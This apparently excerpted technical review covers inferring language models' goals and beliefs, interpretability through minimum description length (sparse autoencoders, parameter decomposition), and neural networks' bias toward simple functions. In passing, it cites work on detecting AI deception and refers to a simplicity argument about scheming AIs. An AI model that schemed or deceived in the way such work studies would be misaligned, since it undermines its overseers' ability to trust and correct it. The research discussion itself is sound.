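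Two sets of beliefs can agree on everything in training but lead an AI to choose different treatments for new patients. In one set, the AI believes the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent, so it would choose the second. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent, so it would choose the first. From the training data, we can infer only that the AI believes the second treatment's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points. In other cases the range can be narrow enough to rule out a choice, particularly if the new situation was common in training.

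Language models combine these difficulties, because we are unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) we can guess fairly safely. If a dog ignores unattended food, we can infer that it doesn't know the food is there, because we are confident that it likes food. We have no similar confidence about what a language model wants. In ordinary conversation, a model also acts only by saying things, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. Models that act as software agents provide more evidence.

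Researchers have therefore brought in assumptions from elsewhere. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses models of how people infer each other's goals. Its results are informative to the extent that those models also fit machines. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes, which are small classifiers used to estimate the agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activations. If an agent walks to the wrong square, and a probe indicates that it believed the target was there, the error lies in its belief rather than its goal. This inference depends on the agent actually using the information that the probe detects.

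In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either behaviour or internals can provide an objective measure of goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They also trained a separate classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal.

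That conclusion seems too strong for the experiment. It is difficult to tell what a network has learned from its raw weights, because the order of its internal units is arbitrary. Running each network on examples from both tasks would usually show which one it had learned. This simpler test works because the experimenters already know the two candidate tasks and can assume that each network is good at the one it learned. The same knowledge and assumption would be enough to tell whether Anna is trying to win.

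## Short descriptions as a standard for explaining a network

Evidence from inside a system helps only if somebody can tell what its parts do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by reverse-engineering trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the aim as identifying what information a model represents and explaining how the model transforms and combines information to produce its behaviour. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the usual work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

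Several explanations can pass all three stages. One proposal is to choose the shortest, which uses simplicity to judge explanations, not to describe what training tends to produce.

### Many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every *circuit*, meaning a subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found that 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly.

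They then tried to interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two methods need different intermediate gates. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with the activity of its units, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. This search found another 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

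Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, perhaps because such a network has less spare capacity. These are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but they think that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why. They found 3,209 circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

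Requiring a closer match to the network does not solve the problem by itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every network is a perfectly faithful but unhelpful explanation of itself, and that changing the level of detail produces other valid explanations. Gauderis and colleagues cite a more extreme result, that one can align any algorithm with any network unless one assumes that networks represent variables linearly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner.

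Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor will help. They ask whether one should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out an explanation in their experiments. However, they measured sparsity as the share of the network's components that a circuit leaves out, which makes coarser distinctions than counting bits. A network with 9 units and 18 connections allows at most 27 circuit sizes, so many of the 85 circuits must have the same sparsity.

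### Activations as a message

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these concepts. An SAE's encoder picks a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary and gives each one a strength. Each feature is also a list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies each chosen feature by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations.

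Standard training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction and for using few features at a time. The number of active features, written L₀, stands in for interpretability, since collecting human ratings at every training step would be impractical. But rewarding sparsity alone favours ever wider dictionaries. If a dictionary has a feature for "red" and one for "car", a red car activates two features. Adding a feature for "red car" reduces that to one. At the extreme, the dictionary has a separate feature for every list of activations in the data. Each input then activates one feature and the reconstruction is perfect, but the SAE has only memorised its data.

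Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They imagine sending the activations for a body of text to a friend, who needs to recover them to within some tolerated error. The sender transmits the feature strengths for every token, and also the decoder, so that the friend can turn them back into activations:

description length = bits for the feature strengths + bits for the decoder.

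This is the two-part code of MDL, with the dictionary as the hypothesis. The first term grows with the amount of text, but the sender transmits the dictionary only once. For example, a dictionary of 25,000 features for GPT-2, at 8 bits per number, takes about 154 million bits. That is 154 bits per token over a million tokens but only 0.15 over a billion, so Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the dictionary's size when the data set is large.

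For each active feature, the message has to state which feature it is and how strong it is. With D features in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the length per token is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

They apply this to an SAE that Bloom published for one layer of GPT-2, and compare it with two extremes, taking B as 7:

| What the sender transmits for each token | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
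|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
| One entry from a dictionary of all possible 128-token texts | 1 | 50,257^128 | About 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they get this by multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them. With the sum, the SAE still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, which recovers only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods recover all of it. On the other hand, the last row leaves out the bits needed to describe an impossibly large dictionary, which would still be substantial when averaged over any realistic amount of text.

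### Features that make sense one at a time

The sender could instead send a much shorter message, the text that GPT-2 read. GPT-2's activations depend only on that text, so a friend who has GPT-2 can recompute them exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token. The sender may also have to transmit GPT-2, but only once, as with the dictionary. If length were the only standard, GPT-2 itself would therefore be the best explanation of its activations.

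To exclude decoders like this, Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition that they call *independent additivity*. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z₁, z₂ and so on, they require that

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A person should be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the results, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine to describe a ball. Without this condition, they would also have to know how features affect each other, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) decoder satisfies the condition because each feature adds its own list of numbers regardless of which other features are active. GPT-2 does not, because the effect of one word depends on the others.

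Independent additivity restricts the search to explanations in a form that people can use, and the shortest description is the standard only within that set. This condition doesn't follow from minimum description length (MDL). The raw activations also satisfy the condition, so description length is still needed to reject them.

### Handwritten digits and split features

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the standard on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels to the same mean squared reconstruction error, 0.015. They then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably increasing the error, which left about 5 bits for each active feature, and calculated how many bits the features took to transmit.

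Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and most of the bits in the description encoded the strengths of those features, which were small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries needed few active features but more bits to specify which ones were active, and their features looked like whole digits copied from the data. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features were longer strokes that could appear in several digits. This result is encouraging, though the evidence that strokes are the better explanation is a visual inspection of sampled features for one simple data set.

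Description length also gives a rule for *feature splitting*, in which larger dictionaries replace one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two features, or with three that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". If H(p) is the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p has occurred, the two-feature version takes H(0.1) + H(0.1). For the three-feature version, the answer depends on how often A and B coincide:

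| Inputs with both A and B | Version | Average active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1 per cent (independent) | Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9 per cent (usually together) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9 per cent (usually together) | Three features | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Sparsity favours splitting in both cases, but description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together, because "both" is then common enough to justify a separate feature.

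The two measures can also favor different encodings when features form a hierarchy. Suppose a fifth of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. A standard SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", which never occur together. An alternative is to first send whether the input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This takes an average of 0.922 bits per input instead of 0.938, but raises the average number of active features from 0.2 to 0.3.

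### Two explanations from one dictionary

Choosing a dictionary still doesn't determine the explanation of a particular set of activations. Suppose a dictionary contains features f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ happens to equal f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃.

The two sides reconstruct the same activations with two active features each, so they are equally accurate and equally sparse. In practice, a feature's label is usually a short phrase summarising the texts that activate it, and the phrases for f₂ and f₃ could be quite different. If every feature had a perfect label, the two explanations would agree, because the label for f₃ would mention its relation to f₁ and f₂. Accepting whichever explanation the encoder gives does little to resolve the conflict, because a different encoder for the same dictionary might give the other one. Standard SAE explanations are *incoherent* in the sense that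 one set of activations can have two conflicting explanations that are equally good by the SAE's criteria.

The formula L₀ × (B + log₂ D) also gives both explanations the same length. A code that assigns fewer bits to common strengths can break the tie. Suppose f₁ has strength 1 in a quarter of the cases where it is active and strength 4 in one case in 64. Those strengths take 2 bits and 6 bits, so the explanation using f₁ + f₂ is 4 bits shorter, other things equal. However, these frequencies depend on which explanations the encoder has produced. If it had usually produced 4f₁ + f₃, strength 4 would be more common and the code would make that explanation shorter instead. Description length therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen an encoder and a dictionary.

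### Dividing the weights

A list of features describes a network's activations but doesn't explain how its weights produced them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply MDL to the weights instead. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + …, each with as many entries as θ. They hope that each component is one mechanism. For example, one component might contain the weights, scattered over several layers, that store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that component should then make no difference to inputs that don't involve the fact.

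Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- *Faithfulness* is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- *Minimality* concerns how few components each input needs. The method estimates how much every component contributes to the output, keeps the k most important, and penalises any difference between the output they produce and the original.
- *Simplicity* penalises active components whose weight matrices have high rank, or which spread over more layers than necessary. A matrix with d rows, d columns and rank r can be written with about 2dr numbers instead of d², so low rank means a short description. Because rank changes in jumps, the loss uses a smoother substitute, the sum of |λ|^p over the matrix's singular values λ, with p between 0 and 1.

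Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers and then reconstructs them, which works because few inputs are active at once. Each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding input is active, so the decomposition should have one component per input. Standard matrix factorisations can't find these 5 components because they give at most 2. The method found all 5, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns (1 is a perfect match in direction), although the components were about 11 per cent too small. A version with 40 inputs and 10 numbers gave similar results. The smaller network was very sensitive to the training settings, however, and needed a special adjustment.

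*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) improved on these scores. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small function to estimate each piece's importance g, between 0 and 1, for a given input. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. It must therefore be possible to remove unimportant pieces wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. On the same two networks, the similarity rose to 1.000 and the sizes were within about 1 per cent of the correct ones.

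The two methods disagreed about another toy model, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input. Braun and colleagues split its output matrix into roughly 100 components, while the stochastic method found 50 pieces that always work together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right, but now think the earlier answer was a mistake caused by a bad choice of k. Their reasons include a cleaner reconstruction of the network's computations. But the "known" answer came partly from the methods under test, so this toy model is weaker evidence than the one with 5 inputs that short descriptions recover true mechanisms.

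The result also depends on how heavily the researcher weights each loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on importance too high, their method also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per input. Reconstruction got worse too, which gave them grounds to reject that setting. In a network where the correct decomposition isn't known, researchers would have to rely mainly on reconstruction error to judge a setting.

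### From toys to language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because the importance of a piece can depend on a word's position. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more for understanding "manager". A function that processes one word at a time would treat both alike, so the stochastic method needed importance estimates that use the whole sequence.

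Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They kept the random removals and added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces to remove. They also found that low rank wasn't a sufficient measure of simplicity, since some rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so they added a penalty on pieces that are important for many inputs.

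The method divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces with an appreciable effect, and each token needed 205 of them on average. With all the pieces switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training computation. With only the important pieces on, it did as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent, so the short description of each input misses a good deal. The decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but failed badly at 160.

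Its clearest success is that the number of pieces it uses barely changes with the size of the dictionary. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of a layer, used almost every feature they were given. The researchers attribute the difference to the removal test. If the method created many narrow pieces for one mechanism, switching on several at once would distort the output. So a strict requirement of faithfulness makes the decomposition independent of dictionary size, and a preference for short descriptions would not have been enough.

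Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. Their method ties each component to a feature in the activations that it reads or writes. They applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared it with the adversarial method on one matrix from each of three models. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four examples that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, their components scored 0.62, and those from the adversarial method scored 0.20, the same as guessing.

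Both methods had the same number of components available and used 32 per token on average, so their descriptions were equally short by a simple count of active components. Yet Cao and colleagues' components were readable, while the adversarial method's scored no better than chance. The adversarial method had produced readable components on the small model it was designed for, so its low score may reflect a failure to train well on a larger one. Cao and colleagues also left out that method's losses for matching the weights and for withstanding removals, because those had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their more readable components therefore don't have to pass the tests that made the earlier decomposition independent of dictionary size.

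### Short descriptions and human readers

Gauderis and colleagues deal with this difference explicitly in a framework they call *compositional interpretability*. They separate a network's wiring from the functions that its parts compute, and require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does. Because the researcher has the whole network, there is no need to trade accuracy against length as one does when learning from limited data. One can fix an acceptable error and look for the least complex explanation within it. Its complexity is the sum of two costs:

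- *Representation complexity*, the bits needed to state the wiring and the function of each part.
- *Interpretation complexity*, the bits needed to connect those parts to concepts that the reader already has.

The first depends only on how one writes the network down. They illustrate it with a classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour, charging 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. The last column shows what happens if a box or wire costs 80 bits instead:

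| Decomposition | Parameters | Boxes and wires | Bits at 16 each | Bits at 80 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided block | 256 | 3 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Separate parts, with animal and colour entangled | 208 | 10 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate parts, with animal and colour independent | 200 | 9 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Separating animal from colour gives a shorter description than the entangled version, however many bits each box or wire adds, because it needs fewer parameters and less wiring. But if each box or wire adds more than about 75 bits, the shortest description leaves the network as one undivided block, which explains nothing.

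Interpretation complexity varies from reader to reader, and Gauderis and colleagues don't measure it. They prove that shortening a representation improves the explanation only if it removes at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation complexity. For example, replacing linear parts with fewer nonlinear ones could shorten the representation but make it harder to relate to human concepts.

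They also show that shortening a representation always makes it easier to interpret if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. They hope such codes exist, because the regularities a network uses to solve a task are often the ones people use to understand it. But this result can't be evidence that short explanations are understandable, since it assumes a code chosen to make them understandable. Carlsmith's notion of trivial simplicity has the same problem.

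A measure of length not fitted to human preferences would provide better evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues, who studied proofs that a model's error stays below some bound and found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. This supports a link between understanding and brevity, but it doesn't show that someone given the shortest proof would understand the model.

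## The bias of neural networks toward simple functions

In the theory of deep learning, random initialization and SGD are thought to bias a network toward simple functions. This bias would help determine which function the network computes, whereas a researcher looking for the shortest explanation of a network is choosing between descriptions of one that already exists. Experimenters can measure part of the bias directly by drawing many small networks at random and counting how often each function appears.

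### How often random parameters produce a function

Suppose someone fills a network's parameters with random numbers, records the function it computes, and repeats this many times. The prior over functions is

P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f.

No training has happened yet, so P(f) depends only on the network's architecture and the distribution of the random numbers. The overfitting parody of the counting argument assumed that every function that fits is equally likely, which would be reasonable if P(f) were the same for all of them.

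Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that P(f) varies enormously. They start from a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is that a function with probability P(f) has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. Anyone who knows how to build the network can work out the code, so a description of the network followed by the codeword for f amounts to a program for f. A function that needs a long program therefore can't be common.

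The bound doesn't prove that networks are biased, since a network that produced all functions equally often would satisfy it too. Valle Pérez and colleagues say only that any bias will take this form. The constant b can also make the bound useless for small functions. A yes-or-no function of 7 bits has 128 possible inputs, so a program for it never has to be much longer than 128 bits. A program that describes a network with several layers could easily be longer than that, and then the bound rules nothing out. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from experiments.

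The experimenters replaced K with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard way of shrinking files. They wrote out a network's answers to all 128 inputs, in a fixed order, as a string of 0s and 1s and measured how well the string compressed. For example, the function that copies the first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. This kind of compression finds repeated patterns but misses other regularities, such as those in the binary digits of π, which a short program can print to any length. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) also correlated with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for f, although the measures captured different regularities.

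Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units, and they drew its parameters up to ten billion times. All the common functions had low complexity. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 draws. If all 3 × 10^38 functions had been equally likely, each would have come up about once in 3 × 10^38 draws.

### Weakening the bias

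These measurements don't show whether the bias is what makes networks accurate. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used the same 7-bit functions and a network with ten layers of 40 units, each of which applies tanh, an S-shaped function, to its result. Drawing such a network's starting weights from a wider distribution makes its behaviour chaotic and weakens its simplicity bias. They varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 and estimated P(f) from 10^8 random networks.

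They then chose a target function, trained networks on 64 of its 128 inputs until they fitted those inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target was simple, networks with a starting scale of 1 generalised much better than networks with a scale of 8. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

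The networks with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the others usually learned a more complex one. Bayes' rule explains how training can favor a function that is too simple. After training, a function's weight is its prior probability if it fits the examples and zero if it doesn't. Suppose a function disagrees with the target on 4 of the 128 inputs. It fits a training set containing a random half of the inputs only if all 4 disagreements fall in the other half, which happens about once in 17 times. Averaged over training sets, its weight will therefore exceed the target's if its prior probability is more than 17 times as high. Under a prior of 2^(−K), it needs to be only slightly more than 4 bits simpler for that to happen. Mingard and colleagues used an approximate version of this calculation to predict how complex the learned functions would be,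 and it captured the main trends for several targets and training set sizes.

### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Even at a starting scale of 8, the networks were far from neutral. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet these networks overfitted. The reason is that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then the chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K is proportional to

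2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

If a is 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If a is 0.8, a particular function of complexity 20 is 2^80, or about 10^24, times as probable as a particular function of complexity 120. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120, so a random network is still about a million times as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20.

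| How the function is drawn | Probability of the simplest functions | Typical complexity | Accuracy after training on a simple target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions equally likely | 3 × 10^(−39) | Close to the maximum | Chance |
| Tanh network, scale 8 | About 3 × 10^(−14) | High | Much worse than at scale 1 |
| Tanh network, scale 1 | About 1 in 90, if it follows the formula above | Spread almost evenly | Good |

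A simplicity bias therefore isn't enough for generalisation, however impressive its size sounds. It has to be strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions. At a starting scale of 1 it nearly was, and ReLU networks behaved similarly. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and it is a very common choice.)

In a further test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the complexity of the target, the error of the learner that chose at random rose steadily. The error of the networks at scale 1 hardly changed, because they almost never found complex functions. In 10,000 runs on 100 training examples, the networks at scale 1 found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while those at scale 8 found none below it.

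This result measures how fast probability falls with each extra bit, which the simplicity argument for schemers left unspecified. For these networks, probability roughly halves with each bit, as in the universal prior. But the bits here measure the length of the compressed output of a function with 128 inputs, so we can't infer from them how much an extra bit in the description of a goal would lower its probability.

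The explanation also depends on the targets being simple. Averaged over all possible targets, the biased networks do no better than the learner that chooses at random. Sterkenburg argues that a Bayesian analysis like this one is useful because it locates a network's assumptions in its prior, but that it can't justify them. Mingard and colleagues take the success of networks on scientific problems as a sign that the natural world has the kind of structure the networks are biased toward.

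### From the prior to accuracy on new data

A theorem connects the prior to accuracy. It concerns a learner that draws functions from P(f) until one fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the learner's expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the whole training set S.

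Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated this bound for networks that sort images into two groups, using 10,000 training examples. For handwritten digits (MNIST), a convolutional network had an error of 2.3 per cent, and the bound was 13.4 per cent. For small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the error was 32 per cent and the bound was 48.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. The bound for digits corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^(−620), whereas a learner with no bias would fit 10,000 two-way labels with a probability of 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010).

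The guarantee in this theorem depends on how much prior probability falls on functions that agree with the data, not on how complex the learned function is. A prior biased toward complex functions would give the same guarantee if the data were complex in the way the prior favoured. Simplicity enters the argument only through the empirical claims that the prior favours simple functions and that real data are simple.

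Image networks provide some evidence for both claims. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell as they increased the starting scale or the number of layers. They measured complexity by the share of images that lie close to a boundary between classes, because they couldn't use compressed output lists here. Random networks with a larger starting scale were more complex by this measure. When they replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same principle applies to them rests on how similar the results look.

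### SGD and random sampling

Nobody could train a network by drawing random parameters until one set fits, because the success rate is 10^(−620). Developers use SGD, and the prior explains their results only if SGD reaches functions about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. To estimate what random sampling would produce, they used a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks with random parameters and can be conditioned on the training data.

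There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random samples. The two methods' probabilities for these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. The probabilities also correlated well in tests with other optimisers, kinds of network and data sets, including film reviews, though less closely where they were harder to calculate.

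The number of possible functions makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. Most of the networks made only a few mistakes on the 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues report that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. A function's probability is then approximately a product of 100 separate error rates, so the match mostly means that networks from SGD and random sampling tend to make mistakes on the same images. The experiment also can't detect functions that SGD reaches much less often than once in a million runs. The idea that SGD follows the prior is a conjecture for functions with high error.

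Later work calls the general idea the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes it as the claim that the relative volume of different regions of parameter space is "the primary determiner, other than the loss" of which networks gradient descent produces. Singular learning theory studies such volumes around a single solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) accepts that gradient descent has useful biases of its own, but interprets the earlier experiments as evidence that volume explains much of generalisation.

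Theoretical results are mixed. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that randomly drawn networks which fit their data generalise if the data contain no errors and come from a rule the network can represent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a deep network, drawing random weights until they fit the data generalises worse as the model gets wider. They describe this as the first case where the method is provably worse than gradient descent.

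The experiments may conflict partly because they used different amounts of data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the experiments for and against the hypothesis had training sets of very different sizes. They applied a sampling method from physics to binary networks to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If this holds for ordinary networks, random sampling is a better guide to SGD when the training set is large.

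### Whether training erases the starting point

The tanh experiments changed the prior by changing the scale of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked whether that scale still matters under the training methods used in practice. They trained ResNet-9, an image network with nine layers, on CIFAR-10 with starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5, and recorded the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy.

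| Training method (batches of 128 images) | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD with a low learning rate, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 points |
| The same, 5,000 passes | Almost unchanged |
| Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | 4.3 points |
| SGD with ten times the learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 points |

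In the first row, all the networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. The standard recipe had the highest test accuracy, 94.2 per cent. Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from the accumulated effect of regularisation (anything that constrains the weights) during training, not from the prior over functions.

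The experiment does not fully support the second half of that conclusion. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant therefore hardly changes what an untrained network computes, so the prior over functions may have been almost the same at every starting scale. The scale does affect how much a small training step changes the weights relative to their size. A recipe that removes this effect could therefore leave the architecture's own simplicity bias intact.

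However, this makes the first row of the table a problem for the claim that SGD resembles random sampling. If the prior was nearly the same throughout, the difference of 26 points must come from how SGD moved through parameter space. The result also affects how to read the image experiments with tanh networks. Mingard and colleagues trained those networks with a low learning rate and stopped as soon as they fitted the data, and training of this kind preserves the effects of the starting scale. A standard training recipe might have reduced the difference they found.

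Some optimisers also change the order in which a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers theoretically on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones one at a time, so the solution gradually becomes more complex. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, learns all the patterns at the same speed, so it lacks this form of simplicity bias.

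Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. They offer the prior as an answer to the first question, and they expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

### Activation functions and tasks

The strength of the bias also depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its result. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for activation functions that improved accuracy on new data. They represented each curve by about 50 adjustable points and trained a new network for every candidate. To measure complexity, they added up the rises and falls in the network's output along a straight line from one training input to another. A function with many sharp jumps therefore scores higher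 than one that changes smoothly.

For image classification, searching for new activation functions gave almost no improvement over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search found a smoothed version much like one already in wide use. But when the network was given the same images and had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing between ten classes, the best activation functions were irregular, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 sets of tabular data, such as records with dates and categories, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with new activation functions matched them. A single activation function learned from 22 algorithmic tasks averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy across them, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

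Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but is too strong for some other tasks. They also suggest that it suits images because researchers developed modern networks largely by trying to do well on them.

The algorithmic tasks show that whether a function counts as simple depends on the measure. One task was addition on a clock with 27 hours. A program for this takes one line, so the function is very simple by program length. But its output jumps from 26 back to 0 in many places, so it is complex by the measure of rises and falls. ReLU networks learned it about ten times more slowly than networks with a suitable activation function. Parity, the question of whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, is also easy to program but hard for networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains in its survey of earlier work that this is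 because parity can't be built up from correlations that involve fewer bits. These cases are consistent with the bound on P(f), which limits the probability of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that every function with a short program will be common.

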